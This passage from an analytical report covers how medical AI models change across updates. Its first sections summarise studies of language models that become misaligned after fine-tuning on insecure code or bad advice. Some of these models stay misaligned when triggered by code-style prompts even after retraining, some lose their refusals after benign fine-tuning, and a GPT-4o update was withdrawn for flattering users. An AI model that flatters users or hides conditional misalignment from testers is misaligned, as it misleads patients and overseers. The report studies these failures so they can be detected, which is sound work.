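Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, by training it further on correct answers. After 35 small training steps on secure code, using fewer than 150 examples, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps. The team did not report the same repair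 for the model trained on bad health advice.

Such quick recoveries may partly reflect superficial features of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, and it seemed to recover after only 40 examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. This is a reason to check the OpenAI result for the same artefact, though it does not refute that result, which used a different model and different data.

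A more serious objection is that retraining can hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard test but still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the insecure code data, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string.

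Diluting the bad data had the same drawback. When a version of GPT-4o was trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The share was 22.3% when a code-style instruction preceded the same questions. Changing the prompt can therefore expose a fault in the fine-tuned parameters, so the workshop's view that prompt changes are lower risk holds only if the maker tests each new prompt with the whole product. Tests of a medical tool should include the templates and record formats that hospitals use, particularly any that also appeared in the training data.

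### How much the measurements can bear

The reported rates depend heavily on how researchers score the answers. In *Position*, a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers with different AI judges and cut-off rules. The misaligned share ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless but odd material. It gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time after training on unpopular artistic tastes and 4.52% after training on toilet humour. A rate of about 5% is therefore weak evidence that bad advice has corrupted a model. The 26.8% rate after training on bad medical advice is much higher, but it comes from a different model and scoring method.

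An overall rate also hides which behaviours have changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, invented facts and excessive agreement with the user. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is:

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

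A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, half of the largest possible increase. The team also gave each fine-tuned model the usual eight-question test, which yields a single rate. Of the pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Two medical products with the same score could thus pose different risks, one by inventing test results and the other by agreeing with a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis.

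The average shift ranged from 0.565 for a Ministral model to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two newest models tested. An older Qwen model of similar size had a shift of 0.197. The same fine-tuning data can have quite different effects on successive foundation models, so a maker that moves to a new one cannot assume its old safety results still apply. Qwen3.8-27B may not be more robust, though. Because of its unusual design, the added parameters reached only some of its internal pathways, which may have limited what fine-tuning could change.

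Screening the training data would be the obvious precaution, but it is hard to tell which examples matter. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied a model that gave misaligned answers 45% of the time after training on bad career advice. They estimated each example's influence from the gradients, then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained:

- removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%
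- removing a random fifth barely changed it
- removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%

Removing the fifth of examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. A random 5% of the bad examples produced roughly the full effect, so a developer who removes only the worst-looking answers may gain little.

### What ordinary medical fine-tuning does to safety

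Ordinary medical fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour, even when developers do not deliberately train it on bad advice. For *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 risky medical queries about topics such as overdoses, covert poisoning and drug interactions. A safe answer withholds the dangerous details and directs the user to appropriate help. The general model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the queries, while its medical counterpart, UltraMedical, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%.

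Another medical version based on Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to only 4.8% of the queries, and a third to 23.9%. The study compared finished models from different developers, so its results don't show which step of training made some of them less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which tested models as controllers for care robots, found UltraMedical consistently safer than its general counterpart. Three other medical model families were less safe than their general counterparts, and the medical models showed no significant safety benefit overall. Refusing to carry out a dangerous command and withholding dangerous information seem to be different enough that a model can improve at one and fail at the other.

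*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test. The researchers fine-tuned eight chat models on only harmless data, producing 138 versions, and measured how often each version complied with harmful requests. In the main experiment, which used seven of the models, fine-tuning on three datasets of general instructions raised compliance by at least 10 percentage points in 54 of 63 runs. After fine-tuning on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compliance stayed within a few points of the original model's.

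That is reassuring for a product that picks answers to exam questions. A chatbot for patients learns from free-form replies, which look more like the general instructions, so its maker should expect a larger loss. Runs with the same model and data but different random starting conditions also differed by up to 26 points. A maker therefore has to test the version it intends to release, because a good result from an earlier run proves little.

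The models whose refusals weakened could still recognise harmful requests. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read harmfulness from each original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions (AUROC of at least 0.9987). Just before the answer began, the gap between the two had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions that now refused less. Unlike in catastrophic forgetting, the distinction remained, but it had less influence on the reply. The classifier shows what information a model carries, but it cannot prove that the model uses it.

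Medical training data can also contain unsafe advice. For *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rate 100,000 question-and-answer pairs from HealthCareMagic, a widely used collection of medical consultations. Only 27.68% received one of the two safest scores on a five-point scale. The team had the AI rewrite 45,000 of the answers, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the rewrites.

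They used these reviewed answers as a guide for choosing further training examples. A program gave every candidate example a weight and adjusted the weights to favour examples that helped the model reproduce the reviewed answers. The final training combined the reviewed and chosen examples with 50,000 unscreened ones:

total loss = ρ × loss on reviewed and chosen examples + (1 − ρ) × loss on unscreened examples

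A larger ρ puts more weight on safety and less on broad medical training. On a test of patient safety, the method beat the best alternative by 4.64 percentage points with a Llama model and 3.00 with a Qwen model. The same AI had rewritten most of the candidate examples and all the reviewed ones, so the program may partly have selected for that AI's style. A real collection without these rewrites would be a harder test.

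### An update that learned from approval

Training a model on users' approval can also make it worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the updated model praised or endorsed whatever users told it. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery. The update had done well in routine tests, and users who tried it before release had liked it.

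A medical tool could go wrong in the same way. Clinicians who use NHS Safe Summarisation can edit a summary and rate its quality. If a maker trained a model on such ratings, the training might reward summaries that read well but leave something out, because a clinician cannot notice a missing allergy without going back to the notes. This would be another feedback loop, in which the distorted record is the users' satisfaction. The delegates at the MHRA workshop also expected clinicians to check less thoroughly as they grew used to the tool. They suggested watching for shorter review times and less feedback, though either can have other causes.

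### Comparing one version with the next

The most direct way to find such changes is to give two versions of a model the same medical task. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites an early example in which researchers gave GPT-4 the questions from a US radiology exam and repeated them several months later. It chose a different answer 25.5% of the time.

That does not prove that the supplier had changed the model. If an unchanged model gives one answer to each question 85% of the time and one other answer 15% of the time, the chance that two attempts disagree is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5%, the same as the reported figure. The researchers also needed to repeat the questions on the same day to separate an update from ordinary variation. The figure doesn't show whether accuracy fell either, since a changed answer can be a corrected one.

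Li and colleagues' test of 1,100 risky queries allows a more recent comparison, although they did not design it for that purpose. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the queries (about two), and the later GPT-5.5 to 4.1% (about 45). GPT-5.5 may still be the better model for other medical work, because the test contains only risky queries and cannot show whether GPT-5.3 achieved its low rate by being overcautious with ordinary ones. A hospital would need results on both kinds of query before accepting the update.

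### Why a single run is not enough

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. The same record can therefore produce a complete summary in one run and an incomplete one in the next. If a model leaves out a particular patient's allergy in one run out of ten, a single test run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and ten runs have a 65% chance of revealing it. Always picking the most probable word removes most of the variation, but a test under that setting is weak evidence of how the product behaves in hospitals that use a different setting.

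Rare errors also require many different records. Suppose an update doubles the rate of serious omissions from 1% to 2%. With 100 summaries per version, there is about a 40% chance that the worse version will show no more omissions than the better one. The number of summaries needed per version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two omission rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 1% and 2%, n is about 2,300.

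Running 230 records ten times each would also produce 2,300 summaries, but it would give much less information, because a record that is hard to summarise once tends to be hard every time. If m is the number of runs per record and c the correlation between runs on the same record, then:

effective number of summaries = total number / [1 + (m − 1) × c]

With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,300 summaries provide only as much information as about 420 independent ones. A maker therefore needs many different records to estimate the overall error rate, and repeated runs on some of them to find patients whose summaries are unreliable.

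### When another AI marks the answers

Comparing two versions on this scale means checking about 4,600 summaries against the original notes. Few makers could pay clinicians to do that for every update, so many will use a second AI system to grade the summaries. Delegates at the MHRA workshop saw practical value in this but warned that the grader may have the same blind spots as the system it is checking. If neither model recognises an unusual brand name as a blood thinner, the first can leave the drug out and the second will pass the summary. The risk is greatest when both come from the same supplier. Li and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade all their models, including GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5.

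A grader can agree well with clinicians and still be too inaccurate to measure rare errors. The AI judge that Shi and colleagues used gave the same safety label as clinicians in 88.8% of the cases they checked. The 11.2% disagreement is large compared with an error rate of 1% or 2%. If a grader catches 80% of serious omissions and wrongly flags 5% of good summaries, a doubling of the true omission rate from 1% to 2% raises the share of flagged summaries only from 5.75% to 6.5%. By the formula above, a maker would need about 16,000 summaries per version to detect that change, compared with 2,300 if the grader made no errors.

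Domingues et al. and Cao et al. each used two graders from different model families, which reduces the influence of any one supplier. In Cao et al., the two graders agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases. Graders that agree can still both be wrong, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. A maker can look for shared errors by deleting known facts from good summaries and counting how many of the deletions the graders find. Clinicians also need to check a random sample of the summaries that passed, because the graders won't flag an omission that they both miss.

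## How to test a new version against the old one

A new version can make fewer errors overall and still make errors that the old one did not, so comparing the two error rates is not enough to judge an update. Small losses that each look tolerable can also add up over many updates, so a product that will be updated often needs more than one good comparison.

### New errors behind a better average

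Suppose a maker tests both versions on the same 1,000 cases. The old version gets 900 right and the new one 920, but only 860 cases are right under both.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new version corrects 60 old errors and introduces 40 new ones, for a gain of two percentage points. The gain would be the same if it had corrected 20 errors and introduced none, or corrected 100 and introduced 80.

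Backward compatibility is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version keeps, here 860/900 or 95.6%. It matters because people learn when they can trust a model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes an experiment in which people labelled objects with the help of an AI that was initially right 80% of the time. For each object, they could accept the AI's answer or, at a cost, work out the label themselves, which always gave the right answer. With practice they learned where the AI went wrong. When an update made the AI more accurate but moved its errors elsewhere, people and AI together did worse than they would have without the update.

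Clinicians could form similar habits. If a sepsis score has always been reliable for patients on dialysis, a nurse may stop double-checking it for them and will not know to start again when an update makes it unreliable. Relearning would probably take longer on a ward than in the experiment, because a nurse may see a particular kind of error only a few times a year.

### Comparing rankings

Backward compatibility depends on the decision threshold. Two versions can both rank every patient perfectly, yet the measure can fall to one half if the maker picks a poor threshold for the new one. It also doesn't suit a score that doctors use without a fixed threshold, for example to decide whom to see first. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, therefore compare pairs of patients, each made up of one who had the outcome and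 one who did not:

rank-based compatibility = pairs that both versions rank correctly / pairs that the old version ranks correctly

In their example, 11 patients form 30 such pairs. The old version ranks 26 correctly and the new one 28, so the AUROC rises from 0.87 to 0.93. The new version gets one of the original 26 wrong, so its rank-based compatibility is 25/26, or 96%.

The two AUROCs set a lower limit:

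rank-based compatibility ≥ (old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) / old AUROC

If the AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.83, the limit is 0.63/0.80 = 0.79, so the new version could reverse up to 21% of the pairs that the old one ranked correctly.

Ötles and colleagues tested whether a maker could avoid such reversals. They used 8,577 patients from MIMIC-III, an earlier edition of the Boston intensive-care database, and predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. They trained each original model on part of a set of 1,000 patients and its updates on part of a set of 5,000, then compared the versions on the remaining 2,577 patients. They repeated this 40 times with different random splits.

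For the standard approach, they trained 150 candidate updates in the ordinary way and picked the one with the best mix of AUROC and compatibility. For the alternative, they built compatibility into the training itself:

total loss = α × ordinary loss + (1 − α) × (1 − approximate compatibility)

The approximation replaces a yes-or-no count of correct pairs with a smooth curve, so the training program can calculate a gradient. With α = 0.5, average compatibility rose by 0.019, from 0.947 to 0.966 (95% interval for the gain 0.005 to 0.035), which means that the share of correctly ranked pairs the update reversed fell from 5.3% to 3.4%. The AUROC changed by −0.009 (interval −0.030 to 0.011).

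These figures come from one of 121 combinations of settings. In 57 of them, compatibility improved significantly without a significant fall in AUROC. The team did not study users, so nobody knows whether a clinician would notice a gain of 0.019.

An exact copy of the old model scores 100% on compatibility but corrects no errors. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports the share of the old version's wrongly ranked pairs that the new version ranks correctly. For the 1,000 cases above, the equivalent figure is 60%, because the new version corrects 60 of the old version's 100 errors.

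### Patients who fall off the list

Siddappa and colleagues used 78,475 emergency visits to one US hospital to simulate an update that adds a new kind of data, available for only some patients. The old model predicted hospital admission from the information available three hours after arrival, excluding laboratory results. One update added those results, which 83% of patients had by then. For comparison, the team also retrained the model on its old inputs.

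The laboratory results raised the AUROC from 0.767 to 0.802. A staff review list of the 20% of visits with the highest scores would contain 38.4% of all patients who were later admitted, compared with 35.9% after ordinary retraining. But among admitted patients who had no laboratory results, the share on the list fell from 18.8% to 4.2%. In a typical test set, the list included 38 of these 889 patients instead of 167.

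Better calibration did not prevent this. Of the visits without results, 22.7% ended in admission. The retrained model predicted 33.9% and the update 26.7%, so the update's lower scores for these patients were more accurate on average. It had learned that untested patients are probably less ill. However, it was no better than before at identifying the sicker patients within the untested group, so the scores of those who did need admission fell too.

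Compatibility measures would not have caught the problem. The team tried an update that kept untested patients in exactly the same order as the original model, but the list still included only 7.3% of those who were admitted, because tested patients had moved above them. Separate thresholds for the two groups solved the problem by keeping untested patients' share of the alerts at its former level. The list then included 18.7% of untested admitted patients and 38.1% of all admitted patients. At a second hospital, the list included 22.6% of untested admitted patients before the update, 4.9% after it, and 22.4% with separate thresholds.

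It is harder to tell whether the plain update is worse for patients. For every untested patient it dropped from the list who was admitted, it added about three tested patients who were admitted. An alert may help more when staff have not yet examined the patient closely, but a retrospective study cannot show that. Doctors may also order tests because they already expect to admit a patient, so the update may partly have learned which patients doctors already expected to admit.

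### The threshold belongs to the version

A new version can also score the same images higher or lower overall. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared two releases of a commercial program that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. They ran both on images from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had a positive laboratory test. The AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.78, and the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61.

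| Version and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People sent for a laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| New version, 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| New version, 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

A clinic that kept its old threshold would have sent 570 more people for a laboratory test and found 17 more cases. The newer version was no better than the old one when its threshold was set to match the old one's sensitivity. Its higher AUROC came from part of the scale that screening programmes rarely use. Most of these people had X-rays that a radiologist had already called abnormal, so specificity in ordinary screening would be different.

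*Beyond overall accuracy*, an article on tuberculosis screening, cites this result to argue that hospitals should govern a software update as a change to a clinical intervention. At the least, the maker has to test each version at the threshold hospitals will use.

### Setting a tolerable loss

A maker can rarely prove that a new version is at least as good as the old one on every measure, because chance alone makes some results look slightly worse. In a non-inferiority test, the maker instead chooses in advance the largest loss it will tolerate, called the margin. The test starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least that much. The version passes only if the data make this implausible:

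lower end of the confidence interval for (new − old) > −margin

A finding of no significant difference, like the Perth team's for monthly and weekly retraining, is much weaker evidence because a small test can miss a large loss. The mortality models trained for compatibility had no significant fall in AUROC, but the interval for the change extended to −0.030, so they would pass a test that allowed a loss of 0.05 but fail one that allowed only 0.02.

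Testing both versions on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because only the changed answers add uncertainty. If b answers out of n become right and c become wrong:

standard error of the change in accuracy = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For the 1,000 cases above, b = 60 and c = 40, so the standard error is 1.0 percentage point and the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0 to 4 points. If the maker had tested each version on a different 1,000 people, the interval would have run from −0.5 to 4.5 points.

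A strict margin needs many cases. If the two versions are truly equally good and disagree on a share d of cases, a test with a 5% chance of passing a version that is worse by the full margin, and an 80% chance of passing an equal one, needs roughly:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d / margin²

If the two versions disagree on 10% of cases, the test needs about 250 cases for a margin of 5 points and about 1,540 for a margin of 2 points. To test sensitivity, all of these cases must be patients with the disease. Makers therefore have a practical reason to choose a wide margin, but the choice has clinical consequences. A 5-point margin for sensitivity allows the new version to miss up to five more patients in every 100 who have the disease.

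### How permitted losses add up

If a non-inferiority test only requires each new drug to be "not much worse" than the one before, a series of approvals can end with a drug that is much worse than the first. Drug researchers have long known about this weakness, which they call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, argue that the risk is greater for software, because companies can change it quickly and easily.

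They consider models that the FDA would judge on both sensitivity and specificity. Their rule accepts an update if neither measure falls by more than the margin and at least one improves. The rule lets a maker trade a little of one for some of the other, which can be reasonable. Now suppose the margin is 0.05, and each update loses 0.025 on one measure and gains 0.0125 on the other, in alternation. Starting from 80% on both:

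| After update | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 77.5% | 81.25% |
| 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| 3 | 76.25% | 80% |
| 4 | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 20 | 67.5% | 67.5% |

Each update meets the rule when the maker compares it with the version just before it, but after 20 updates the model has lost 12.5 points on both measures. Every test result was correct, so larger test sets would not prevent this decline. They would speed it up by making each small gain easier to confirm.

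Comparing with the original version would stop this at the second update, which is worse than the original on both measures.

### Six approval policies

Feng and colleagues simulated six policies for deciding which updates to release. Two of them are to approve every update and to never update. Two others use the rule to compare each candidate with either the first version or the last approved version. The last two compare each candidate with every version approved so far and also limit the errors that build up over repeated testing.

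One of these limits the bad approval count, which is the expected number of bad approvals in a recent window. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. In the simulations, the window covered 15 rounds of updates and the limit was 0.2.

The maker divides that 0.2 among the candidates it tests within the window. Each candidate's share is the chance its tests allow of a wrong approval. If each share is 0.02, ten candidates use up the total, and the maker has to wait until the oldest tests leave the window before it can reuse their share. With an endless window, the maker could never reuse any of the 0.2 and would eventually be unable to approve anything.

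The maker tests each candidate against the oldest approved version first, then the next oldest, and stops at the first failure. Because the candidate must pass every test, the maker can run each test at the full 0.02 level without raising the overall chance of a wrong approval. The maker can also repeat the tests for a few rounds as new patients' results come in.

The other policy limits a ratio:

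expected bad approvals / expected (1 + new benchmarks)

A benchmark is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark on at least one measure and no worse on the others. Each new benchmark gives the maker more budget, so a maker that keeps improving its product can update faster. The ratio's denominator excludes ordinary approvals because a maker could inflate their number by switching back and forth between two similar models.

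The table gives average sensitivity over 50 simulations for three kinds of maker. The results for specificity were similar, except that the never-updated model's was higher (68.8%) in the last column.

| Policy | Updates get slowly worse: final sensitivity | Updates improve, then worsen and improve by turns: final sensitivity | Updates use ever more training data: average sensitivity over the run |
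|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with last version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Limit the bad approval count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Limit the ratio | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first scenario, the maker always submitted a candidate that was slightly worse overall than the version in use. When candidates were compared with the last version, about nine such updates passed in 200 rounds, and sensitivity fell by seven points. In the second scenario, comparing with the first version worked badly because the model had improved a great deal by then. Later versions could lose most of that gain and still pass.

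The two policies with error limits avoided both failures but delayed improvements. When more training data steadily improved the model, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, but the cautious ones took longer to get there, so patients would have had the weaker model in the meantime. Feng and colleagues also point out that these policies cannot control errors indefinitely without becoming very slow. They suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

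### When the patients change as well

All these policies assume that the population and the source of data stay the same. In a further simulation, every model's performance rose and fell over time. The limit on bad approvals still worked when each candidate stayed worse than the version in use. It failed when the candidate was sometimes better and sometimes worse, because a candidate could pass while it was better and decline afterwards. Average sensitivity was then 68.7% with updates and 71.2% without. A method that assumes a fixed population is therefore least reliable under drift, which is a common reason for updating a model.

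Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposes a method for changing populations. It runs several approval policies side by side, from approving everything to approving nothing, and gives more weight to those whose models have recently done well:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−λ × recent loss)

Here λ sets how quickly the weights change. If two policies start with equal weights and have recent losses of 0.1 and 0.3, their weights become 58% and 42% when λ is 1.6, the average value in the simulations.

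The system can also abstain and leave the case to a clinician, for a fixed penalty that the maker sets in advance. If policies that release models do badly, the system shifts weight toward abstaining. Feng proves that if the population changes by no more than a set amount at each step, the average loss will not exceed the penalty for abstaining plus a chosen margin. No such guarantee is possible without abstention, since even the original locked model can get worse.

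A test on MIMIC-IV simulated a maker that retrained its hospital mortality model every three months for about ten years. The loss of the locked model, which was never updated, rose from 0.08 to 0.10. The average loss was about 0.08 with Feng's method and 0.075 when every update was approved without a test. Approving every update gave the lowest loss because retraining happened to work well in these data, which a maker cannot know beforehand.

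The method would be awkward to use in a hospital. It blends the predictions of several versions and sometimes abstains at random, so chance would decide which patients get a prediction, regardless of how hard their cases are. It controls only one measure of loss. It also needs the true outcome for every patient in the monitoring sample, and a model that changes treatment alters those outcomes.

### Using the same test cases again

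New test cases with confirmed diagnoses are expensive, so a maker may want to test every update on the same set. But each result reveals something about those particular patients. A maker that keeps only the changes that pass will gradually fit its model to the test set, even if it never trains the model on those cases.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked at the FDA, simulated the effect of reusing test data in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. The simulated maker starts with the best possible model, so any change can only make it worse. It tries 50 changes on the same 100 cases and pushes further in the same direction whenever one passes. Each test on its own has a 10% chance of passing a bad change, but the maker approved at least one worse model in 75% of simulations. By the end, its tests indicated that the AUROC had risen by at least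 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

The remedy starts with having someone other than the developers hold the test set and tell them only whether each update has passed. Even these answers give the developers information about the test set, which they can use when choosing the next version. Depending on the answers, a sequence of 15 pass-or-fail tests could include any of 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 different tests. A standard correction divides the allowed error among all of them. If the total is 10%, each test gets about 0.0003%, which is so strict that hardly any good update would pass.

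The team found two ways to make the tests less strict while still controlling the error. First, when an update passes, its share of the allowed error goes to later tests. Second, successive versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so 15 tests of similar models carry less risk than 15 tests of unrelated ones. The calculation can account for this, especially if the developers write down in advance how they expect to update the model.

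In a simulation with 800 test cases and up to 15 mostly beneficial updates, the standard correction approved two updates on average, and the final AUROC was 0.75. Passing on the unused error raised the average to 4.5 approvals. Adding the written plan raised it to 5.5, with a final AUROC of 0.80. The team also used 500 intensive care admissions to repeatedly test a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure, and the methods ranked in the same order. In that test, each update also had to keep the average predicted risk within 5 points of the observed rate.

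### A real update: Fibresolve version 2

Fibresolve is a program that reads chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024, along with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that allowed for later updates. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports the test of version 2. At least one author is affiliated with IMVARIA, the company that makes Fibresolve.

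Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second image model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). Version 2 combines the outputs of both models. If any of the three extra values is missing, the program uses version 1.

The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 with IPF and 217 with other lung diseases. The plan set a margin of 10 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity.

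| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily. It found three more patients with IPF and gave three fewer false alarms, a net gain of six correct answers. The two versions agreed on 96.7% of patients, so ten answers changed, of which eight must have become right and two wrong. Version 2 therefore kept 220 of version 1's 222 correct answers, a backward compatibility of 99.1%. The published intervals imply that one of the two new errors was a missed case of IPF and the other a false alarm.

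The paper's description of the improvement as modest and not statistically significant is fair, but the significance test it reports does not measure accuracy. The test compared how often each version answered "IPF", and because both did so for 63 patients, the p-value could only be 1.00. A test of the ten changed answers, eight better and two worse, gives a p-value of about 0.11, which is still too weak to establish that version 2 is more accurate.

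A version whose true sensitivity was 10 points lower would have had at most about a 5% chance of passing the non-inferiority test, but a version with a smaller loss could have passed. If version 2 had found three fewer patients instead of three more, the interval would have run from −9.1 to +1.2 points, which is still within the 10-point margin. The plan also required sensitivity to be significantly above 30%, and that version would probably have failed this requirement, since finding 31 of 83 patients gives a p-value of about 0.09.

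The margin is wide for a program that finds only 41% of cases, because a drop of 10 points would mean detecting about a quarter fewer patients than version 1 does. IMVARIA took the margin from the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance, so the margin reflects the uncertainty of an earlier study rather than a judgement about how many missed patients are acceptable. To test for a margin of 5 points, the company would need about 150 patients with IPF instead of 83, assuming the versions disagreed as often as these two.

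For 29 of the 300 patients, the lung measurement was missing and version 1 produced the answer in both arms. Their results could not differ, so only the other 271 patients, 75 of whom had IPF, could reveal a difference between the versions. Including all 300 fairly represents how the product works in a clinic with similar gaps in its records, but it makes the versions look more alike than they are.

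The test was also too small to find rare or local problems. A new kind of error that affects one patient in 200 has a 22% chance of not appearing in a test of 300 patients. In patients whose lung capacity was well preserved, sensitivity was 11.8% with both versions, so the extra information did not help detect early disease. When the team left out three groups of diagnoses that other studies often exclude, specificity was slightly lower with version 2 (88.0%) than with version 1 (89.0%).

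All 300 patients had already been in the study that supported version 1's authorisation, so the test is not a new independent validation, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge. But none of the patients was in the training data, and reusing them once for one planned change carries little of the risk in the 50-change simulation. The risk would grow if IMVARIA tested versions 3, 4 and 5 on the same patients and adjusted each version based on the previous result.

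As the paper describes it, the framework compares each new version with the originally authorised one. That guards against a gradual decline below version 1's performance, but if a later version reached a sensitivity of 60%, the next could drop to 45% and still pass. IMVARIA could prevent this by testing each candidate against both the first version and the best so far, preferably on patients whose data it has not used before.

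## Change-control plans, staged release and rollback

IMVARIA set the tests for Fibresolve version 2 in advance, in its predetermined change control plan (PCCP). A maker with such a plan commits to its tests before it knows the results, so it can't widen a margin to let a disappointing version through. But a version that passes every test can still go wrong on a hospital's live data, so the maker also needs to release it in stages, monitor it and be able to roll it back.

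### The three parts of a US plan

The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over them in December 2022. The agency published its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it under the same title in August 2025. The August text replaced the earlier one but kept the same three parts:

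- The description of modifications lists the changes the maker intends to make, in enough detail to test each one. It also says whether people or software will make them, and whether every copy of the device will change or only some.
- The modification protocol covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and install the update. It includes the pass marks.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

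The maker of a ward deterioration score might want to retrain it every year. It could promise in the description to use the same type of model and the same inputs, with records from the latest five years. The protocol could require testing on new cases from three hospitals that supplied no training data, and allow sensitivity to fall by at most two percentage points at the alert threshold that hospitals will use. The impact assessment might list the risk that patients without laboratory results stop appearing on the alert list, and refer to a separate test for them. If a retrained version fails any of these tests, the maker cannot release it under the plan.

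A plan cannot cover a new intended use. Extending the score from adults to children, or from use by nurses to use by patients at home, would need a new application. A maker also cannot get advance permission for "improvements to accuracy" in general, because nobody could write a test for an unspecified change. Changing the plan itself usually needs review too.

US law also limits how far changes under a plan can spread to other products. Most devices reach the market because their makers show they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If that existing device has changed under a plan, the maker of the new one must compare it with the version the FDA originally cleared. Otherwise, the performance losses permitted in one product could become the starting point for the next, a form of bio-creep between companies.

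Most AI devices on the US market have no change-control plan. The American Hospital Association counted more than 1,240 authorised AI devices in late 2025, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, and many predate the final guidance. Existing plans vary a lot in how large a change they allow. The iLet's plan covers new types of insulin, while Fibresolve's allowed a second image model.

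### The rules in Europe, Britain and China

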